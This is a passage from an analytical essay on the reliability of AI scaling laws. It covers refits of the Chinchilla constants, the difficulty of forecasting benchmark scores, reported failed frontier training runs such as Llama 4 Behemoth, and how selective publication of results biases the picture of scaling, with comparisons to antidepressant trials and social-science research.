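The original constants fitted the recovered data poorly. They also implied that a developer with Chinchilla's budget should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants gave about 20. The original confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

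One cause was that the published text rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value in comments left in the paper's source file. The more serious cause was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

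The correction hardly affects the advice about model size and data. Under the corrected formula, using 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20 with Chinchilla's compute budget would raise the loss by only about 0.004, so a developer can miss the best split by a wide margin with little effect on loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice held up under various changes to the original analysis.

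The correction changes the forecasts more. For Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.92, which is 0.23 above the floor E. The corrected constants give 1.97, which is 0.16 above a higher floor, so further scaling from that point could reduce the loss by about 30 percent less than the original constants implied. The new floor is also uncertain, since it rises from 1.82 to 1.89 if the five excluded runs are included.

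### How much the fit depends on the person fitting

Besiroglu and colleagues at least had a chart to work from, but Li and colleagues found that many papers provide much less. Of the 51 scaling papers they surveyed, 45 stated a numerical law, but only 28 described their curve-fitting method and only 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. Analysis code was available for 19 of 42 papers. Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or operations, and this counting was one of the things that had gone wrong in 2020.

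To see how much such details matter, Li and colleagues repeatedly fitted the Chinchilla formula with different choices. They used the data recovered by Besiroglu and colleagues, the runs from Porian and colleagues, and their own new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The fitted law depended heavily on the range of data Li and colleagues included. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law gave an optimal ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP. When they kept only runs with at least 22, the optimal ratio was above 22. A team that tests only the ratios it already believes in can therefore confirm them by mistake. Results also varied dramatically when Li and colleagues used one learning rate for all models, as a team might do to save money.

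The starting point of the fit also mattered. A fitting program begins with a guess at the constants and improves it step by step until it finds no better values nearby. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a fit that started from the published constants ended at almost the same constants, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replicator who used the published values as a first guess would have missed the error.

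The choice of error measure made less difference, and several fitting programs usually agreed. Li and colleagues trained small models, so some of the instability may come from having little data. But most of the papers they surveyed also relied on small models and few runs.

Better software solves only part of the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and the Apple runs of Krajewski and colleagues. They then searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those the procedure produced. At 300 times the largest training budget, these equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

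Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure often stops before it reaches the best fit. Its error was between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible value. Mlodozeniec and Frei avoided this problem by writing a program that divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any fit within each box could have. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the others into smaller ones until the answer is guaranteed to be as close to the best as the user asks. Even so, on artificial data, they found two fits that had errors within 1 percent of the lowest, but whose estimates of the required compute differed by a factor of 75.

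These factors correspond to small differences in loss, because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 10^24 FLOP to 14 times as much lowers the loss by only about 0.05. Marin's forecast extrapolated over the same 300-fold range and came within 0.2 percent of the true loss. But a forecast that is nearly right about loss can still be badly wrong about how much a lab will have to pay for compute.

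### Benchmark scores are harder to predict

The published evidence is weaker on what a model can do, which is what most people care about. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed 46 tasks from a single study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several bodies of text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent.

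That figure has become a popular summary of the field, but it covers only the tasks in one study and is weak evidence of how often published scaling laws fail in general. Lourie and colleagues also sorted the plots by informal criteria, calling a task "predictable" if performance rose without too much variation around the trend. They argue that researchers would disagree about formal criteria as well, which is fair, but another team could easily have counted 15 or 22 predictable tasks. On the remaining 28 tasks, scores sometimes rose noisily or stayed flat and then jumped, and sometimes fell, went up and down, or showed no trend.

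Their examples of how easily a trend can change are more troubling than the count. In one, the trend depended on which text researchers used to measure loss. When they measured loss on text from C4, a web collection, models trained on another web collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster on the reading-comprehension test CoQA than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve faster. The models and their test scores were the same both times.

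Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and a second study. On three tasks, the two studies found clearly different patterns, even though both had trained models on C4. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. Scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues left another test out of their analysis because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

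Multiple-choice scoring explains part of this irregularity, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Unlike pretraining loss, a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right one of four answers a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model is marked correct. If one of them gets 0.5, the model is marked wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability would therefore not predict the score.

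Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result tracked training compute across the models in a family. On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they used the logarithm of the right answer's probability, but for only about 40 percent when they compared that probability with those of the listed alternatives. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily help, because probability can shift from one wrong answer to another and change a score without any opposite change to cancel it.

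This is a convincing account of why accuracy on multiple-choice tests can be erratic while loss is smooth, but it can't explain irregular scores on tasks where the model writes its own answer.

Krajewski and colleagues showed that direct forecasts of accuracy can nevertheless work. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and used a simple formula:

-log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. If α were 0.2, for example, a model that scored 50 percent would reach about 65 percent with ten times the compute and 76 percent with a hundred times. Many earlier forecasts used compute to predict loss, or a similar measure, and then used that to predict accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues found that errors accumulated over the two steps and that the direct formula extrapolated better.

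The study by Krajewski and colleagues had several advantages over those that Lourie and colleagues compared. One team trained all the models with the same recipe and, for the main test, kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed. It also excluded from the fit any runs that scored less than five points above chance, where results are noisiest. The choice of formula remains open. A more flexible formula with additional constants had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points against 2.0, but did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues released their losses and scores, so anyone can try another formula on the same runs.

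### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is probably still the most famous success of scaling laws, but the evidence it published in 2023 is a single chart, in which a dotted curve through the smaller models continues to GPT-4. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gave the form of the equation but not its constants. OpenAI said it withheld details of the model and its training because of competition and safety.

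A reader could recover the points from the chart, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with Chinchilla, and check whether the curve fits them. But nobody outside OpenAI could measure another model's loss on the company's internal code, repeat the small runs, or find out whether OpenAI had left any out.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability was narrower than its reputation suggests. It covered only problems that every model used in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, because OpenAI had no good way to estimate lower success rates. The GPT-4 report plotted results for one of the six difficulty groups and described the other five in a sentence. It also included a task on which three earlier OpenAI models had done worse as they got larger, while GPT-4 did very well. Anyone extending the trend from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse. OpenAI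 said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large runs.

### Which results can a reader rely on?

There is strong evidence, at the scales outsiders can reach, that loss falls smoothly with scale and that parameters and data should be increased at similar rates. Different teams have found both with different code and data, and the main conflicting result now has a good explanation. The balance between parameters and data need not be exact, because a moderate error raises loss only slightly.

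The constants are much less reliable, especially the floor and the exponents, which determine how much a very large run will gain. They depend on how carefully researchers tuned their smallest models, which runs they kept and when their fitting program stopped, and readers usually can't see any of this in the finished formula. Poor tuning of small models and the fitting error in the Chinchilla paper both made the gains from scale look larger than they were. Two cases are too few to establish a bias, but they are a reason to be careful with optimistic extrapolations. Benchmark forecasts need even more care, since the wording of a test or the number of answer choices can change the trend.

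Outsiders were able to correct the Chinchilla formula only because Hoffmann and colleagues had published a chart showing hundreds of runs. A reader with only the formula could have noticed that its 70 tokens per parameter didn't match the 20 used for Chinchilla, but could not have worked out the right constants.

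## What happens to training runs that disappoint?

Frontier labs rarely publish anything as revealing as the Chinchilla chart about their failed runs, meaning runs that they abandoned or that finished below their expectations. Most public knowledge of these runs comes from anonymous employees, outside analysts and a few open projects. These sources often establish that a model disappointed its developers, but they are less reliable about the cause, which determines whether the failure is evidence against scaling.

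### Six kinds of failure

| What went wrong | Weak claim: loss keeps falling predictably | Strong claim: scale keeps bringing large gains in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or numerical breakdown | No bearing | No bearing |
| Software bug | No bearing | No bearing |
| Poor data or recipe | No bearing, unless better data does not exist | No bearing, with the same exception |
| Loss worse than forecast, and no fault explains it | Evidence against | Some evidence against |
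| Loss as forecast, but little gain in capability | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| Good model, but too costly to serve | Evidence for, if the loss met the forecast | Evidence for |

Both claims are about models that developers trained competently, so a run that failed because of a broken chip or a bug refutes neither. A failure caused by bad data usually doesn't either, since another lab could use better text. But the weak claim assumes that data grow along with compute, so a lab that used poor text because it had run out of good text would have found a real limit.

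While a run is going badly, it is often hard to tell these cases apart, because bugs, rounding errors and bad data can all push the loss above its forecast. GPT-4 may have been an example. In notes from 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh relays an unnamed person's claim that GPT-4's training was slow and went wrong at first because of rounding. The chips in a large run each calculate part of an update and then add their results together, and OpenAI was reportedly doing these sums in FP16, a 16-bit number format. The gaps between the numbers FP16 can represent widen as the numbers grow. A program that starts at zero and repeatedly adds 1 in FP16 gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 falls in a gap and rounds back down. Small corrections to a parameter can be lost in the same way when they are added to a large total.

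OpenAI presumably fixed the bug, since GPT-4's final loss matched the forecast. If it had given up instead, a leak about the run might have looked like evidence that scaling had stopped working.

Anyone who blames a bad loss on a bug is predicting that the loss will return to the forecast curve once engineers fix the bug. The lab can check this by restarting the run. Outsiders can't, so they can't distinguish a correct diagnosis from an excuse. Dwarkesh's informant also expected new kinds of fault to appear at each larger scale. If so, small runs can't reveal them all in advance, and some large runs will miss their forecasts even if the weak claim is true.

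Some faults make a run look better than it is. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI tracked GPT-4.5's progress on internal code. The model seemed to be generalizing well until OpenAI realized, partway through the run, that its programmers had copied some of that code from public sources and the model had memorized it. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 also used internal code, though there is no evidence that the same problem affected it.

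A lab may also hold back a model that works because it is too expensive to run. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a larger model needs more compute for every answer. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and the smaller Maverick had 17 billion, so Behemoth needs about 17 times as much compute per token. Even if Behemoth were clearly the better model, it might not be worth the extra expense. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies in 2025 lacked the chips to both scale up pretraining and serve their customers. Post-training offered similar gains for far less money.

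### What becomes of the model

Labs rarely announce that a run has disappointed them. Engineers may restart it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) or change the training recipe and continue. If the finished model is decent but worse than planned, the lab can release it under a more modest name, as OpenAI reportedly did when it released Orion as GPT-4.5. It can also use the model to train smaller ones, as analysts believe Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Opus, or drop it without comment. Renaming makes a failure especially hard to trace, because outsiders who have heard about a troubled project can't tell whether it was later released under another name.

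### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta introduced Behemoth on April 5, 2025, when it released Maverick and the smaller Scout. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth was still training but already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta had also used Behemoth to teach Maverick through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the one token that actually came next.

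News of Behemoth's problems came from anonymous sources. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, that Meta had put off its release from June to the fall or later, and that senior executives blamed the team behind Llama 4. Meta did not comment. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) pointed out that the company had never publicly committed to a release date. In July, sources told the New York Times that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of underwhelming internal results, and that testing had stopped when Meta set up its new Superintelligence Lab. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a spokesperson did not comment on whether Meta was moving away from Behemoth but said, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically."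 Meta appears never to have released Behemoth or announced its cancellation.

Patel and colleagues believe that four things went wrong. One was how Behemoth assigned tokens to experts, the parts of a mixture-of-experts network that each process only some of the text. The usual method sends each token to the experts that score highest for it, but some experts then get too many tokens and others too few. Meta started with the reverse, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. With eight tokens and four experts, for example, each expert might take two. This balances the work, but whether an expert takes the third token can depend on how well the seventh scored. During training, the model therefore gets hints about later text that it won't have when it writes an answer one token at a time. Meta switched to the usual method partway through, and Patel and colleagues say the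 result was meaningfully worse than if it had used that method from the start. Dwarkesh heard a similar rumor.

Another suspected mistake was chunked attention, which saves memory by dividing a text into blocks. In most layers, a token at the start of a block can't draw on anything in the previous block, which seriously handicaps a model that has to reason through many pages of its own working. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the problem. They also say that Meta switched mid-run from public web data to text from its own crawler, which it struggled to clean and deduplicate. They believe Meta adopted some design choices without properly testing them in smaller experiments, and that nobody in charge decided between competing research directions. Siegler quotes a press report in which insiders describe one such dispute, over whether Llama 4 should use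 mixture of experts at all.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from analysts, not Meta. If it is right, Behemoth failed because of its recipe and data, and the failure is not evidence for or against either scaling claim.

Behemoth was also a poor test of scale because it may have used only 1.4 times as much compute as the largest Llama 3 model. Meta said the Llama 4 training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth went through 30 trillion once, the rule of six gives 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about 3.6 × 10^25. Patel and colleagues think Behemoth needed more text than Meta's figure suggests, but even 60 trillion tokens would make the ratio less than three. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an increase of that size lowers the loss by only 0.005 to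 0.015. The formula was meant for ordinary networks, and a mixture-of-experts model should reach a lower loss with the same compute. But any large improvement would have had to come from this new design, where the problems reportedly were.

### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei chips. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) cites three people who said Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. Persistent technical problems forced DeepSeek to return to Nvidia chips for training and keep Huawei's for running the finished model. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed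 its latest AI model after technical issues* describes how Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a successful run.

If the sources are right, the run failed because of a hardware breakdown and is not evidence about scaling. The run may not have involved pretraining, since DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model.

It is also unclear what happened to the project. A week after the report, DeepSeek released V3.1. In *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, Goldman (2025) described it as optimized for Chinese chips. DeepSeek's next major model was V4. Work that began as R2 may have gone into either model, both or neither.

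### Meta and xAI in early 2026

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed its next model, code-named Avocado, from that month to at least May. Gruber (2026) quotes the report, in which unnamed insiders said the model had fallen short of its leading rivals on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. It did better than Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, but worse than Gemini 3.0. Reuters reported the same ranking from its own source.

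Around the same time, Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. SpaceX had acquired xAI a month earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Six of xAI's twelve co-founders had left since January, and only two remained besides Musk. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that he had also admitted that xAI's Grok models trailed rivals in coding.

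In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, treats the two setbacks as failed experiments. He argues that many people believed the way to human-level AI was to spend more on compute and data, and that two of the world's richest men acted on that belief at enormous cost without getting what they wanted. Marcus concludes that the belief is holding up poorly. He wants the field to work on explicit models of the world and on neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbols and rules.

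Neither case was clearly a failed run, which is one problem with this argument. Musk was talking about a company, and he did not say that any model had missed a forecast. Avocado was reportedly better than Meta's previous model, so Meta was disappointed by its position relative to competitors. Those competitors, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also scaled up using broadly the same approach. If they got better results from it, the approach alone can't explain why Meta and xAI fell behind.

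Poor execution explains a disappointing training run at least as well as a failure of scaling does. A company that loses half its founders in a few months will probably have trouble training good models whether or not scaling works. In *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) blame bloated management and over-engineered technology for a series of expensive missteps at Meta.

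Meta's later releases also fit this explanation. In April 2026, it launched Muse Spark, which was probably Avocado under its public name. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each model has to validate the methods before the company trains a larger one. Patel and colleagues thought Behemoth had lacked this discipline. Muse Spark still trailed two Chinese open models on most benchmarks, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). But in October, Meta announced the next step on the ladder in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and claimed state-of-the-art results on agentic tasks. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with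 OpenAI, Anthropic*, also reported Meta's claim to be competitive at the frontier.

This recovery is evidence against the view that scaling stopped working with Avocado. It doesn't show that scale caused the improvement, because Meta had also changed its team, data and methods.

Marcus could have made a stronger case with Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Transformer notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. This is modest evidence that extra compute can't make up for weaker methods. A better test of the strong claim would compare Grok 4 with a smaller model that xAI trained using the same methods.

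Marcus is right that money and chips are not enough. His opponents should also worry about their habit of blaming poor execution, since they can do so after any failure. That explanation is useful only if they can say beforehand what a well-executed run should achieve.

### Projects that publish their troubles

Meta was once unusually open about its difficulties. In 2022, its researchers trained OPT-175B, an open counterpart to GPT-3, and published the engineers' logbook. Lockwood, who writes about computing infrastructure, cites it for its detailed record of errors and fixes during two months of training on about 1,000 chips. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, according to the paper on the model, and the team had to replace more than 100 machines.

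The more instructive problem was that the loss sometimes stopped falling and shot up. OPT-175B used FP16, which turns very small numbers into zero and can't represent any number above 65,504. To keep small updates from vanishing, the training program multiplied the loss by a scale factor before it calculated them, then divided the result by the same factor. Whenever a number became too large, the program skipped that update and reduced the factor. A typical failure and repair went like this:

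1. The loss began to climb and did not come back down.
2. The engineers saw that the scale factor had collapsed toward zero, a sign that numbers were repeatedly growing too large. The outputs of the model's final layer had also grown sharply.
3. They went back to a checkpoint from before the trouble. They learned to choose one at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the final layer's outputs would shrink.
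4. They lowered the learning rate and resumed training.

They also put a tighter limit on the size of each update early in the run. At one point they tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. As a result, the learning rate followed a jagged, unplanned path. The final loss of such a run depends partly on improvised repairs, which a scaling-law forecast from small, clean runs can't account for.

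BigScience, an international research collaboration, had a similar experience before training its open 176-billion-parameter model, BLOOM, the same year. It spent months on a 104-billion-parameter test model, also in FP16, and the loss kept diverging whatever the engineers tried. They documented the failure publicly. For BLOOM they switched to BF16, which can represent far larger and smaller numbers but with fewer digits, and training went much more smoothly. Other developers could see from the two projects' public records that training very large models in FP16 was risky.

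OpenAI was training GPT-4 at about the same time. If Dwarkesh's informant is right, that run also had trouble with FP16, and the public learned of it secondhand about four years later. The lesson was different, though, because BF16 would have made GPT-4's reported problem worse. BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16, so it loses small additions even sooner.

A few projects still work in the open. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Its report on OLMo 2 traced sudden jumps in loss partly to documents with long repeated sequences, which other developers can now filter out. Marin opens a public record of each experiment before running it. Its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model describes how repeated loss spikes led the team to change the architecture partway through training. Readers of these records can see the repairs as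 well as the final score, and can judge whether a problem during training was a bug or something more fundamental.

### Why companies stay silent

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding details, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A report on a failed run may help a rival more than a report on a successful one, because it could save the rival from spending tens of millions of dollars on the same mistake.

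Meta also had investors to consider. It planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending for 2026, Reuters reported, and the Behemoth delays had already raised concerns inside the company about its AI investments. An official account of what went wrong would have encouraged shareholders to raise the same concerns. It could also have made hiring harder, since a detailed history of bad decisions would have attracted few of the researchers Meta most wanted. In the summer of 2025, Meta was typically offering those researchers $200 million over four years, according to Patel and colleagues. Existing staff also have reason to keep quiet when executives are looking for someone to blame.

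Lawyers probably also advise against disclosure. An honest explanation of a data problem would have to describe the data, and authors or publishers could use that description in a copyright suit. For example, Patel and colleagues say that every leading lab except Meta trains on material from YouTube, and a company would rather not confirm that kind of detail.

Writing up a failed run also takes time from engineers whom the company wants on the next one, and explaining the failure requires testing the suspected causes. Porian and colleagues could test one cause at a time because their runs were cheap. Repeating Behemoth's run once, at the speed Meta reported and $2 per chip-hour, would take 32,000 chips about 48 days and cost about $74 million. A company has little reason to spend that much on a model it has given up on, so in some cases the lab itself may not know why its run failed.

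## How does selective publication distort the picture?

When companies publish their good runs but not their bad ones, anyone who averages the published results will overestimate the benefits of scaling. This is selection bias, since the published results differ systematically from the unpublished ones. The size of the bias depends on how much runs vary and how selectively companies publish.

### A worked example

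Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score on some capability index by 1 point on average, and that the gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. About two thirds of runs then gain between 0 and 2 points, and about one in six lowers the score. If labs publish only gains above 0.5 points, the lowest 31 percent of runs go unpublished, and the average gain among the rest is 1.51 points. A reader of the published record would overestimate the average gain from scaling by about half.

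Labs may also keep their best results secret so that rivals can't copy them. If they hide gains above 2 as well, the published average falls to 1.21. Both figures come from the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with one or both ends cut off:

Published mean = μ + σ × (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (Φ(b) − Φ(a))

μ is the true mean and σ the true standard deviation. The cutoffs a and b are the lowest and highest gains labs publish, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so a is −0.5 and b is 1. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the share of runs labs publish. With no upper cutoff, φ(b) is 0 and Φ(b) is 1, so the result is 1 + 0.352/0.691 = 1.51. With both cutoffs, it is 1 + (0.352 − 0.242)/(0.841 − 0.309) = 1.21.

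| What labs publish | Share of runs hidden | Average published gain | Standard deviation of published gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gains above 0.5 | 31% | 1.51 | 0.70 |
| Gains below 2 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gains between 0.5 and 2 | 47% | 1.21 | 0.42 |

Hiding failures makes scaling look better than it is, and hiding successes makes it look worse. When labs hide both, the cutoff closer to the mean has the larger effect. If results were normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and labs hid everything below 0.5 and above 1.5, the published average would be correct even though 62 percent of the runs were missing.

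Published gains vary less than real ones in every case, and less than half as much in the last row of the table. A reader would conclude that scaling is much more predictable than it is, even if the average were correct.

The example is extreme because the standard deviation across runs is as large as the average gain. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the cutoff of 0.5 would hide only 2 percent of runs, and the published average would be 1.01. Selection therefore threatens the strong claim more than the weak one. Pretraining loss seems to vary little when a competent team follows a tested recipe (Marin's largest run came within 0.2 percent of its forecast), while benchmark gains vary far more.

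### Selection that gets stricter with scale

Selective publication can leave the slope of a trend unchanged if the selection is equally strict at every scale. Suppose that, at each scale, labs publish only models that score no more than half a point below the true trend. Every published average is then 0.51 points too high, but a line through those averages has the correct slope.

The slope goes wrong if labs are pickier about large runs, and they probably are. Marin opens a public record of every experiment, but its largest Delphi run used 10^23 FLOP. A company with a run a thousand times larger has investors and competitors to think about before it reveals anything. In the next example, the true score rises by exactly 1 point for each tenfold increase in compute, and individual models again scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1:

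| Training compute (FLOP) | True average score | Models that labs publish | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0 | All | 0.00 |
| 10^23 | 1 | Those no more than 1 point below the trend | 1.29 |
| 10^24 | 2 | Those no more than 0.5 points below the trend | 2.51 |
| 10^25 | 3 | Those at or above the trend | 3.80 |

A line fitted to the published averages rises by 1.26 points instead of 1 for each tenfold increase. This kind of selection can also hide a plateau. If the last tenfold increase had added only 0.71 points, the published averages would still show a gain of 1.00.

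A fixed standard has the opposite effect. If labs published only models that scored above 0.5, most models at 10^22 FLOP would fail, and the lucky ones that passed would average 1.14. Nearly every model at 10^25 FLOP would pass, so the published average there would be 3.02, almost exactly the true average. The slope between those two points would be 0.63, which would make scaling look less useful than it is.

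### Where results drop out

Results drop out of the public record at three stages: before a large run begins, when a company decides which models to release, and when authors decide which numbers to report.

Labs use small experiments to choose which large runs to start. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has said that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. This is sensible, and both scaling claims are about well-trained models anyway, but it means that large runs test only the recipes that looked best at small scale. Nobody finds out how the others would have performed in large runs, including any methods that save compute mainly at large scale.

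Choosing the best small experiment can also make scaling look worse than it is. Suppose a lab tries 20 equally good recipes whose losses differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the losses are normally distributed, the lowest will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.037, below the mean. That luck won't carry over to the large run, so if the lab extrapolated from the lowest loss, the large run would do worse than predicted even if loss followed the scaling law perfectly.

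The choice of which models to release is the most visible of the three. Meta's Behemoth, for example, is missing from any chart of released models. Delayed models are also missing until they are released. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August 2026, so a chart drawn that summer would have left it out.

Authors then choose which numbers to report about a released model, so a report can give too favorable an impression even if every number in it is accurate. They may have scores on dozens of benchmarks, from several checkpoints and with various prompts. OpenAI's chart of its GPT-4 programming forecast, for instance, showed only one of six groups of problems.

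### Two fields with complete records

No frontier lab publishes a full list of its runs, so outsiders can't calculate how much selective publication distorts the record. Researchers have calculated this in medicine and social science, where an outside body kept a list of all the studies.

The best-known case concerns antidepressants. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), say in advance how they will analyze the data, and report the results, good or bad. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

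The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read the journals would therefore have seen positive results in 94 percent of the published trials, although the FDA judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive.

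Turner and colleagues also measured the effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. Their figures make it possible to separate the effect of missing trials from the effect of how authors reported the rest:

| Trials included | Source of the results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All 74 | FDA | 0.31 |
| Only the published ones | FDA | 0.37 |
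| Only the published ones | Journals | 0.41 |

Selective reporting within articles can distort the results almost as much as leaving out whole trials. Missing trials account for 0.06 of the inflation, and selective reporting accounts for another 0.04. The 11 misleading articles highlighted some other favorable result in place of the registered outcome, and nine of them omitted the registered outcome altogether.

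The bias made the drugs' effect look about a third larger than it was, but Turner and colleagues found that each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when they included all the trials.

Journal readers had little chance of noticing the problem. One common check is a funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its precision, which can look lopsided if small unfavorable studies are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the plots of the published data showed no sign of this for any of the drugs, although the unpublished share reached 67 percent for one of them. This may be because the unpublished trials in Turner and colleagues' data were about as big as the published ones, so leaving them out created no gap among the small trials. Such checks would probably work even worse on a few large AI runs.

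Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Companies had openly reported 47 percent of the negative trials, up from 11 percent, and the inflation in effect size had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. Stricter rules on registering trials had come into force in the meantime, though changing attitudes may also have helped.

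Selection can be just as strong without the obvious financial motive that drug companies had. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 survey experiments from TESS, a program that runs experiments for American social scientists on representative samples of adults. Reviewers had approved every design in advance, and each study had enough participants to detect a reasonable effect, so a null result was hard to dismiss as the product of a poor study.

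Researchers had published about 60 percent of the experiments that strongly supported their hypotheses but only 20 percent of those with null results. They had never written up 65 percent of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to whether it was published, so journals were not the main obstacle. When Franco and colleagues asked researchers why they had not written up null results, 15 of the 26 who gave detailed answers thought that such results had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. Two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, based on smaller and less representative samples.

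Selective reporting also occurs within papers from the same program. *Underreporting in Political Science Survey Experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2015) compared questionnaires with the resulting papers and found that about 80 percent of the papers left out some experimental conditions or outcomes.

There has been progress here too. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) found that researchers had published 75 percent of the significant results and 46 percent of the others from TESS experiments between late 2012 and early 2018. The share of null results that nobody wrote up had fallen to 28 percent. These figures come from a survey of the researchers, and about a third of those invited didn't reply.

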